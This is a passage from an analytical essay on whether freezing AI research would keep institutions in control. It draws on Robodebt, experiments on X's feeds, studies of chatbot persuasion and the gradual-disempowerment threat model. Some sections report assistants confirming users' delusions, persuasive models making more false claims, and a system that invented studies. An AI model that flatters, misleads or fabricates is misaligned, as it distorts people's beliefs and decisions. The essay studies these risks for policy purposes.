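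Armies have the least time to correct mistakes. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, a human approved every strike but sometimes had little time to find an error. In 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data to help commanders decide faster. Faster decisions can save soldiers' lives, but they may also leave less time for review.

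### Is it already too late?

The welfare cases strongly support one half of the objection. A freeze on AI research would not have prevented Robodebt, whose central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system". According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission described a rigid set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. Institutions can evidently lose control of their decisions through technology that no restriction on AI research would cover.

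For the same reason, however, the cases are poor evidence that AI systems have become powers in their own right. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) treat the scheme as a lesson in the danger of replacing human judgement with automation. Automation did replace judgement about individual debts, but people used their own judgement when they designed the scheme, hid the legal advice and defended the results for three years. Describing Robodebt as an actor, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose for some AI systems, might make it easier for the responsible officials to blame the software. Their framework seems more useful for systems whose behaviour nobody chose or could have predicted.

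The other half of the objection, that limits now come too late, is harder to defend. Chin and colleagues observe that losing control at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. The staff who handled Robodebt files had lost control over the calculation, but the minister could end it with an announcement, and people still received benefits afterwards. The Dutch state could also do without SyRI. In these cases the technology was easy to switch off, but it was hard to get anyone with authority to do it.

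To deal with that difficulty, the royal commission also recommended that the tribunal publish its important welfare decisions, that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that officials finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Each measure would have blocked one of the ways the departments ignored a warning. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and the Ombudsman. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, had warned in the overview reproduced by the Tasmanian Times that everything would depend on the will of the government of the day.

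Correction may also be harder when the system is a language model. Robodebt applied one rule to everyone, so a single court declaration undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. If a model had written a separate, plausible explanation for each debt, there would have been no common rule for a court to strike down. Claimants might have had to contest their debts one at a time, or obtain the department's records to show a statistical pattern of errors.

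## How do deployed systems already shape what citizens believe?

Institutions eventually corrected Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal partly because citizens noticed something was wrong and objected. The second objection to relying on a research freeze is that social media feeds and chatbots already influence what citizens read and believe, and a freeze would leave those systems running. Institutions might keep all their legal powers but answer to a public whose opinions depend partly on systems that no institution oversees.

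Experiments leave little doubt that these systems can change opinions. It is much less clear how long the changes last or how much they affect institutions.

### How a feed chooses what to show

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed adds posts from other accounts and changes the order. Typically, a model predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results to score the post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

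Suppose that a like counts for 1, a repost for 2 and a reply for 10 (made-up weights). A user has a 6 percent chance of liking a photograph of a museum, a 1 percent chance of reposting it and a 0.1 percent chance of replying. For an argument about immigration, the chances are 3, 1 and 2 percent. The scores are

museum: 0.06 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.09

immigration: 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.25.

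The feed therefore ranks the argument first, although the user is only half as likely to like it. The score doesn't depend on whether a post is true. If the user replies, the model learns from the reply and may predict more replies to similar posts, so the next day's feed could contain more arguments.

Many researchers suspect that this loop makes people more hostile to their political opponents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found only partial support for this idea on X. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. A feed that ranks by engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

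### Two experiments on X

In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi and colleagues also tested how hostile posts affect the people who see them. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving hostile posts down for some users and adding them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

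The researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. That is a large change for one week, but the estimates are imprecise. The effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

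Nobody knows whether the shift lasted, because there was no later survey. The extension also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) reports a longer experiment, which tested X's own algorithm rather than one the researchers had designed. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some people who hadn't used it in a while, and off for others.

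| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

These figures are percentage-point differences from people who kept their old feed. All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the changes from switching it off were. Switching the algorithm on moved people by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of political attitudes, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

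The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and some people began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts, so returning to the chronological feed would not have restored what they used to see. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched to the algorithmic feed.

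The asymmetry casts doubt on an earlier, more reassuring result. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. But that experiment only switched the algorithm off, and if the algorithm's influence persists afterward, we would expect no effect even if it had changed people's opinions years before.

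However, the switched-on comparison included only 1,206 people, all of whom had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment. They may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which might explain some of the asymmetry. The effect also came mostly from Republicans and independents. Another platform, or X under another owner, might push people in a different direction or not at all.

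The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. If other platforms work like X did in 2023, switching to that feed would let users stop the ranking but would do little in the short run to reverse its effects.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

A feed mostly selects posts that other people have written, but a chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with chatbots change people's minds and what makes some models more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0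 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
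| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

OpenAI's changes to the post-training of GPT-4o therefore made a bigger difference than researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The estimate may even overstate the effect of size in commercial models, since size and persuasiveness were not reliably related among models that their developers had tuned in different ways.

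The fourth row of the table shows how few resources somebody would need to make a persuasive model. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

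A limit on large training runs would hardly affect this method. Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, which is below the 10^24 that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit, and anyone can already download it. To see how much of the agreement's allowance for further training (10^23 operations) this method would use, suppose that each of the 56,000 conversations has 3,000 tokens and that the model learning from them has 400 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so one pass through the data needs

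6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^8) ≈ 4 × 10^20 operations,

or about 1/250 of the allowance. The lengths and sizes are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

An inspector who measured only computation could not tell whether a company was tuning a model to persuade voters or to answer questions about parcels. Governments could ban persuasion training, but they would have to enforce the ban by examining what models do.

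Greater persuasiveness often came with less accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims do not seem to have caused the added persuasion, because a model explicitly told to invent information was no more persuasive. More likely, models that make many claims get a larger share of them wrong.

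### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also beat professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points.

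The models' advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model took less than a second to write 294 words. When the researchers restricted the models to short messages at human speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. This suggests that the models did better because they could fit more claims into a conversation, not because they were wiser or more sympathetic. It is also a reason to doubt that they would win by as much in speech, where they would have to talk slowly enough for people to follow.

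The models could also move people to act. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more. The sums were small, but the canvassers raised real donations for a living.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed many of the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about politics. The AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had become too small to detect. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

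About six sevenths of the effect had disappeared, so a single conversation rarely changes someone's politics for good. But the rest faded surprisingly slowly. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change can last.

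### When the user wants to hear it

In these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade. Most people use chatbots for other things, and a model can mislead them simply by agreeing with what they already think. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for the risk that the assistant would distort the user's picture of reality, take over their moral judgements, or make personal decisions for them. It rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed somebody's delusion about a government plot.

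Severe distortion of reality was the most common of the severe dangers, but it appeared in only 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that this would still be a large number across a popular service. With 100 million conversations a day,

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

of them would involve severe distortion, which is about 28 million a year. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users, so 100 million conversations a day is a cautious assumption. But the rate comes from Claude, and the researchers expect other assistants to differ.

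The 76,000 conversations would not involve 76,000 different people, because someone with a persecution fantasy may return to it many times a day. The rate could also be too high. If the rating model wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two thirds of the reported cases. The researchers found that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that test is too coarse to rule out such errors. They also did not compare these conversations with what people hear from friends or in online forums, where plenty of people confirm each other's delusions.

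In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had filed documents, ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. But the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, and most people who act on bad advice probably never come back to tell the chatbot, so the researchers would have missed most of the consequences.

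Perhaps the most worrying finding is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of any of the three dangers. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which deserves credit for publishing such a result about its own product.

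### From opinions to institutions

Changing citizens' minds does not by itself take control away from institutions. Democratic institutions are supposed to respond to persuasion, and a parliament that follows a public convinced by good evidence has not lost control. Chatbots can also correct mistaken beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which chatbots talked people into them.

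The direct effect on elections is probably small so far. If a campaign's chatbots talked with 5 percent of voters and each conversation had the full immediate effect of 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points. Ten months later, 0.1 points of that shift would remain. These points measure agreement with a policy, and none of the experiments measured how anybody voted. A rival campaign's chatbots would also cancel some of the effect, and voters may be unwilling to discuss politics with a machine for 14 minutes, as people in the 2026 experiments typically did for pay.

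Repeated use of chatbots might affect political opinions more than a single conversation does, but nobody has measured what happens over years of use. The effects might build up, or people might grow sceptical of what chatbots tell them.

Newspaper owners have always had some of the same power over opinion. Conversation is more persuasive than print, but only moderately. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that reach usually matters more than persuasiveness, which gives a television advert seen by millions an advantage over a chatbot that few people want to argue with.

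The bigger difference is that everyone can read what a newspaper prints, so a rival can answer a misleading article and a regulator can keep a copy. A personal feed or a private conversation leaves no public record, so institutions have trouble finding out what citizens are being told. Both teams that studied X worked without the company's help and had to recruit users who would install software to record or change their feeds. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that such an experiment had until then been almost unattainable. An election authority that suspected a platform of favouring one side would need the same information before polling day.

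Citizens cannot easily do this checking themselves. In the 2026 experiments, people were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on whoever builds and runs the models. They also warn that a developer could influence public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. The developer's staff would not have to answer to the public for that influence.

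These systems affect the press more directly than any other institution. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, posts from news organisations made up 27 percent of the chronological feed but 11 percent of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent. People kept following news accounts, but the algorithm showed them fewer of the posts. A newspaper that uncovered the next Robodebt would therefore reach fewer people, and officials could ignore it more easily.

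Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) argue in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* that institutions need citizens who understand public roles and responsibilities, such as what a judge may do and what a voter owes to others. In their view, this understanding was declining before AI, and AI now makes the decline worse by treating public questions as matters of individual choice. This concern is plausible, but they tested only three small and fairly old models, and did not test whether using one changes how people think about institutions.

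A research freeze would do little about any of this. It might keep models from becoming somewhat more persuasive, but X could cut the share of news in its feed again the next day, because reordering posts does not require a better model.

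## Would institutions keep losing control if AI stayed at today's level?

A research freeze would leave today's risk scores, feeds and chatbots in use, perhaps for decades. Institutions might go on losing control even if nobody ever broke the freeze, for two main reasons. First, present AI may damage institutions simply by working as its designers intended. Second, institutions serve people largely because they need them, and AI gives institutions a way to need people less. A freeze would come too late to prevent any damage caused by the design of present AI, and how well it kept institutions dependent on people would depend largely on how many people today's models can replace.

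### Does present AI damage institutions by design?

Hartzog and Silbey argue from AI's affordances, the properties of an object that encourage some uses and discourage others. A coffee mug's design encourages people to lift it to their mouths, and an AI system's design encourages them to hand over a piece of work and accept the result. Their argument covers generative AI, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated content moderation. They think that people who use these systems as intended will gradually weaken the institutions they work in, whether or not anyone wants that.

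In their view, AI erodes expertise both when it is right and when it is wrong. If AI does a job well enough, managers replace people with it to save money. New employees then no longer learn the job from their predecessors, and the institution loses the small adjustments people make when they pass on knowledge. If the AI makes mistakes, somebody has to find and fix them. One of their examples is Elsa, an AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration used for parts of its approval process. Elsa reportedly made up studies. A reviewer who had followed the research for twenty years might notice that a study did not exist, but one who had learned the field from Elsa probably would not.

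They also argue that AI undermines decisions by hiding the rules behind them. When an insurer's AI filter selects which medical bills to cover, the patient may learn only that treatment now costs more. Somebody chose the rule, but the patient can't see it, so they can't argue that it is unfair. Automation also removes the people who might refuse to carry out a bad decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, disobeyed orders by not reporting an attack to his superiors, and the warning turned out to be a system error.

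Their third concern is that AI isolates people from one another. Their example is "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. In a study they cite, 54 percent of recipients came to see the sender as less creative, half came to see the sender as less capable, and 42 percent as less trustworthy. Colleagues who think badly of each other will find it harder to settle disagreements or pass on what they know.

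All of this can happen with today's models, and some of it probably does. But the examples don't show that the design of AI makes it unavoidable. Insurers refused bills without a proper explanation long before they used AI, and a law could make them give reasons whatever software they use. A colleague who sends careless work loses respect even if he wrote it himself. Robodebt hid its rule from the people it harmed, even though the rule was simple arithmetic. Petrov's story is a good reason to keep a person between a warning system and a missile, but an army can do that and still use AI to analyse the signals.

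Hartzog and Silbey anticipate this reply and discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to use AI in public offices only where humans remain accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and the office keeps its legitimacy. They answer that organisations under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken these safeguards, and that we can't expect everyone to resist shortcuts indefinitely. This worry is reasonable but concerns incentives more than design, and rules can change incentives. They seem to accept this when they warn of what will happen "without rules to mitigate AI’s cancerous spread".

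One of their own footnotes describes how law schools protected themselves from relying on commercial legal databases. Lexis and other database companies offered the schools cheap access on the condition that they train students on the companies' platforms. The schools noticed that they were becoming dependent, so they built free public databases of legal information and helped others do the same, without anyone having to halt research into databases.

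Hartzog and Silbey call AI a death sentence for civic institutions, but the remedies they suggest, such as addressing inequality and acting locally, are surprisingly mild. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed this mismatch in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, an interview for Lawfare, along with the case for AI tools built for particular institutions. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, praises their paper but thinks its criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. A freeze might prevent the invention of a better approach, but a court could still adapt an existing model to show a clerk its sources and leave the conclusion blank.

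### Compared to what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (2026; abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*) that every claim that AI destroys something needs a baseline, and that Hartzog and Silbey never state theirs. Their baseline seems to be institutions as they ought to be, such as universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that reliably hold the powerful to account.

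Perlman points out that real institutions often don't work like this. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but Perlman wants them to examine those failures directly and ask when generative AI might reduce them. He does not predict that it will, and he thinks forecasts of doom and of utopia are both simplifications.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the legal journal Jotwell, quotes Perlman's example of legal advice. An AI system may give worse advice than a competent lawyer, but many people can't afford a lawyer, so their alternative is no advice. Horwitz mentions that law school deans have reasons to embrace AI and that Perlman used Claude to help draft the text, but neither fact weakens the argument.

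Perlman asks the right question, but the answer can change over time. A tenant who asks a chatbot for help may do better this year than a tenant with no help. But the court may still get worse over the next twenty years if fewer young lawyers learn to build a case. The best baseline is therefore where an institution would be heading without AI, which may not be good either.

Horwitz thinks many institutions were in decline before generative AI arrived, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. He points to polls in which public trust in these institutions fell year after year. He also gives the example of the New York Times, where reporters in 2020 criticised the opinion editor, James Bennet, although their department had no authority over the opinion pages. The publisher gave in to demands that Bennet attend all-staff meetings, and later fired him. To Horwitz,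 this showed that people had already stopped accepting institutional roles.

His example is debatable, because the reporters' protest could also count as the kind of dissent that Hartzog and Silbey admire in Petrov. But his general point seems right. If trust was falling before AI, AI did not start the decline, although it may be speeding it up. Freezing AI, or even removing every AI system, would not be enough to restore trust. Hartzog and Silbey agree that removing AI would not necessarily repair an institution.

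Horwitz sees the disagreement as between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Perlman favours, and a precautionary approach to a loss that might be catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution makes most sense where an institution could not recover what it lost, and the loss of human skill is probably the most likely to be permanent.

### How can an institution lose a skill while its work improves?

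In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI system that performs every task perfectly once somebody has specified the goal. Yao argues that an institution could still suffer "capacity dissolution", in which the work continues but people lose the ability to explain, challenge or correct it. For example, a public agency might send an applicant a clear and correct decision even though nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule exists.

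Losing a skill is often harmless. Most people can't navigate by the stars and don't need to. A doctor doesn't have to calculate every risk score by hand, but should notice when a score is implausible. The danger is that people stop practising a task that also taught them judgement. For example, trainees learn which facts matter by writing case notes.

According to Yao, the early signs of this loss look like progress. Hospitals receive more complete summaries and agencies classify cases faster. The problem appears only when a clinician has to reconstruct a recommendation or a caseworker has to justify a refusal. By then, the office may have reorganised its work on the assumption that nobody needs to do either. Each successful use of AI can also remove an opportunity for staff to practise these skills.

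None of this requires AI to improve. Suppose that a benefits office has 100 fraud investigators who learned the job before it introduced a risk score. Ten percent of the investigators leave each year, and their replacements learn to investigate only with the score. After *n* years, the number who have ever worked without it is

100 × 0.9^*n*,

which is 59 after five years, 35 after ten and 12 after twenty. The decline would be faster if those who stayed got out of practice. But if the office trained one recruit in five without the score, the number would eventually settle at about 20 instead of falling to zero.

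There is still little evidence that AI use destroys professional skills. Yao makes a conceptual argument and does not measure any loss. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which knowledge workers said they put less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI, but people can make less effort without forgetting how to do the job. AI use could plausibly erode skills, but nobody knows how quickly this would happen in a court or a ministry.

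A freeze might make the loss slightly easier to manage. If the model behind the score stayed the same for ten years, staff could learn where it tends to go wrong and teach new colleagues what to look for. They can hardly do this when the supplier replaces the model every few months. But the freeze would not stop experienced investigators from retiring.

### Why might institutions stop serving people?

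AI can also weaken people's control by doing their work well, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper, which gives the process its name, notes that people influence the economy and the state deliberately, through votes, boycotts and choices about what to buy. They also have influence that is easier to overlook, because companies and governments can't function without them.

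In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay has accounted for around 60 percent of national income for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people want it and have money to buy it, which most of them earn by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that destroyed all its followers would have nobody left to spread it.

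AI could also do the same work more cheaply. A person needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules for people but not for software. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they may stop training for it years beforehand, which makes the change more likely.

Competition then rewards organizations that replace people with AI. A company that requires human approval for each decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government may fear falling behind another state. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

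Kulveit and colleagues also think that losses in one part of society will cause losses elsewhere. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a sensible remedy can shift the problem. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, they will have an income again but will rely on a state that no longer needs them.

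In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable but lose most of their influence over what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

The historical premise is plausible, though it may exaggerate how much a state's dependence on its citizens matters. Kulveit and colleagues' main precedent is "rentier states", countries that live on oil revenue and often give their citizens little say. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. It already had strong institutions, and it continued to tax its citizens. Democracies also pay pensions to people who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Legal rights can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other citizens still have the power to defend those rights.

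### Which parts of the argument survive a freeze?

Freezing AI at today's level would limit the tasks in which it can replace people, but institutions would still serve people partly because they need them, and companies would still compete. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI keeps improving, if only by small steps, until it is better than people at almost everything. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do everything. If a freeze stopped the process early enough, workers might even be better off than before.

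To see how much the limit matters, suppose that a state raises 100 units of revenue, of which 50 come from taxes on labour. If AI replaces 20 percent of that labour,

50 × (1 − 0.2) = 40

units remain. If it replaces 90 percent, only 5 remain.

| Share of labour that AI replaces | Revenue from labour | Total revenue if nothing fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 40 | 90 |
| 60% | 20 | 70 |
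| 90% | 5 | 55 |

This assumes that all work yields the same tax, that the people AI replaces find no other taxed work, and that wages, tax rates and the other 50 units stay the same. Many people would find new jobs, which would make the loss smaller, but those who didn't would spend less, which would reduce sales taxes and make the loss larger.

A state that still gets 40 units from labour has a strong reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. A general strike would quickly empty the treasury. At 5 units, the state could ignore a strike, especially if it made up the missing 45 units by taxing AI companies. The companies would then have far more influence over the state than the workers would.

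Nobody knows where today's models fall in this table. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work, with minimal oversight, in more than a quarter of American employment. If AI took over 95 percent of the work in a quarter of employment and none elsewhere, about 38 of the 50 units would remain. The projection predates the 2026 models, so the true share may be higher. But employers don't automate everything they could, and customers and courts may object when they try.

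Falling costs could also increase the replaced share during a freeze, even though the freeze would keep the models' capabilities roughly fixed. Suppose that existing models can do 60 percent of all paid work well enough, but are cheaper than people for only 20 percent of it. If costs fell until the models were cheaper for the full 60 percent, labour revenue could drop from 40 units to 20.

The same thing happens with individual tasks. Say a clerk's work on a file costs an office $20. Using AI instead costs $24 for computing and $6 for a person to check the result, so the office keeps the clerk. If cheaper computing brings the $24 down to $12, AI costs $18 in total and the office has a reason to switch. The cost can't fall below $6 as long as somebody checks the result. Even under a freeze, an office that wanted to save still more would be tempted to drop the check, and would then be unlikely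 to notice mistakes.

People's power to refuse to cooperate is more vulnerable to existing models than their role as taxpayers is. Kulveit and colleagues note that security forces consist of people who can disobey, and that AI could make surveillance much more extensive. A person reading one message every ten seconds for eight hours a day would get through 2,880. Without AI, a government would therefore need about 174,000 readers to cover every private message in a country of 10 million people who each send 50 a day. Any of those readers could refuse to take part or warn the public.

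A small language model could do the reading instead. If a message contains 50 tokens and the model costs 20 cents per million tokens, reading all 500 million messages would cost

500,000,000 × 50 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 = $5,000 a day.

The price is a guess, but even at a hundred times that price the model would be far cheaper than the readers. The government would still need people to make arrests, because today's robots can't, but it would need fewer police to stop a protest if it knew who was planning it. A research freeze would not prevent this surveillance, which could begin without any improvement in AI.

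Losses of control could still reinforce each other under a freeze, because companies would keep earning money from existing models and could use it to influence politicians. But if most people still had jobs, they could also spend their wages, join unions and go on strike. At today's level of capability, people seem much more likely to lose control over particular offices and services than to permanently lose control over humanity's future. A state that used existing AI to watch its citizens closely could be an exception within its own borders.

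### Would it be easier to stop AI from replacing people?

If freezing AI at today's level would prevent the worst version of gradual disempowerment, it would protect against a slow loss of control as well as a sudden one. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the best reason to prefer a freeze to other remedies. He thinks that stopping gradual disempowerment by controlling how people use AI would take "far more restrictive and ubiquitous interventions" than preventing the systems from being developed. If he is right, people who doubt that governments can coordinate to pause development have even more reason to doubt that they can coordinate to restrain deployment.

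Few companies can train a frontier model, but millions of employers can use one. To stop them from replacing people with superhuman AI, governments would have to supervise decisions in almost every workplace, at home and in every competing country. Even then, an employer could keep a human manager who approved whatever the AI suggested. Mowshowitz asks what human oversight would achieve if the overseers didn't understand the decisions and knew they would lose their jobs for slowing things down.

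This is a strong argument for limiting research into systems that could replace most people, but it is much weaker for today's models, because nobody can prevent the development of models that already exist. Governments also don't need to control every use of these models to keep institutions in charge. They could protect human work in a few important places, such as courts, tax offices and the police, while letting shops use AI to write advertisements. That would require rules on deployment, but not the universal supervision that Mowshowitz has in mind.

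Mowshowitz agrees with most of what Kulveit and colleagues say, but he doubts that the link between taxes and political representation is crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remark that 47 percent of Americans paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. In his view, people are protected because they can strike, rebel or simply not be there to do the work. If he is right, the revenue example matters mainly as a rough measure of how much work the state still needs people to do. The result is similar, since a state that gets only 5 units from labour has little to fear from a strike.

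He also says it is "not impossible" that humanity already passed the point of no return when DeepSeek's open-weight model r1 became available. If so, a freeze would be useless against gradual disempowerment. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, and it is hard to see how r1 alone could make most human work unnecessary.

### Could trustworthy AI advisers prevent it?

Some people doubt that humanity would gradually lose control if AI did what its users wanted. People could ask their AI advisers whether this was happening, and a trustworthy adviser would warn them and suggest what to do. On this view, the main task is to make AI trustworthy, and gradual disempowerment would then need no separate solution.

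Kulveit and colleagues reply that every AI system could follow its instructions while society moved in a direction nobody wanted. For example, ten companies might each be able to save 5 units by replacing their staff. Each time one does so, all ten lose 1 unit in sales, because the former staff have less to spend. A company that replaces its staff therefore gains 5 − 1 = 4 units compared with keeping them, whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each ends up 5 units worse off than if none had (5 − 10 = −5).

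Understanding the problem would not be enough for a chief executive to solve it. An honest adviser could explain all of this and still recommend replacing the staff, because if the other nine companies went ahead, a company that held back would lose 9 units instead of 5.

Good advisers could help the ten companies negotiate an agreement, or help voters demand a law. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But an agreement needs somebody who can enforce it, and the companies that gain most from replacing people would have money to oppose it. Better advice would therefore help most while courts and regulators still had the authority to act on it.

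The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, raises a different objection by asking when humans were ever in control. He also doubts that AI systems would join forces against people. He thinks Chinese and American systems would have little reason to cooperate, and he expects AI systems to keep each other in check. Mowshowitz replies that human preferences have shaped events even though no single group was in charge, because every past system needed human cooperation. The argument also doesn't require AI systems to conspire, because owners who let their AI act freely would outcompete those who supervised it closely, until hardly anyone was supervising.

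Mowshowitz's reply is convincing for AI that is better than people at nearly everything, but less so for existing systems, which can make expensive mistakes when nobody supervises them. Klarna's return to hiring suggests that the company that removes the most humans does not always gain a competitive advantage. Cowen's optimism is therefore easier to defend if a freeze holds.

Mowshowitz sees some hope in asking an AI system that is both trustworthy and more intelligent than people for help. He would not make this the main plan, because society might take irreversible steps before it got the answer. During a freeze, people would have no AI adviser much better than today's, but they would have more time to work on the problem and would still be doing most of the jobs that give them a say in how to solve it.

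## Could a restriction on AI research itself weaken institutions?

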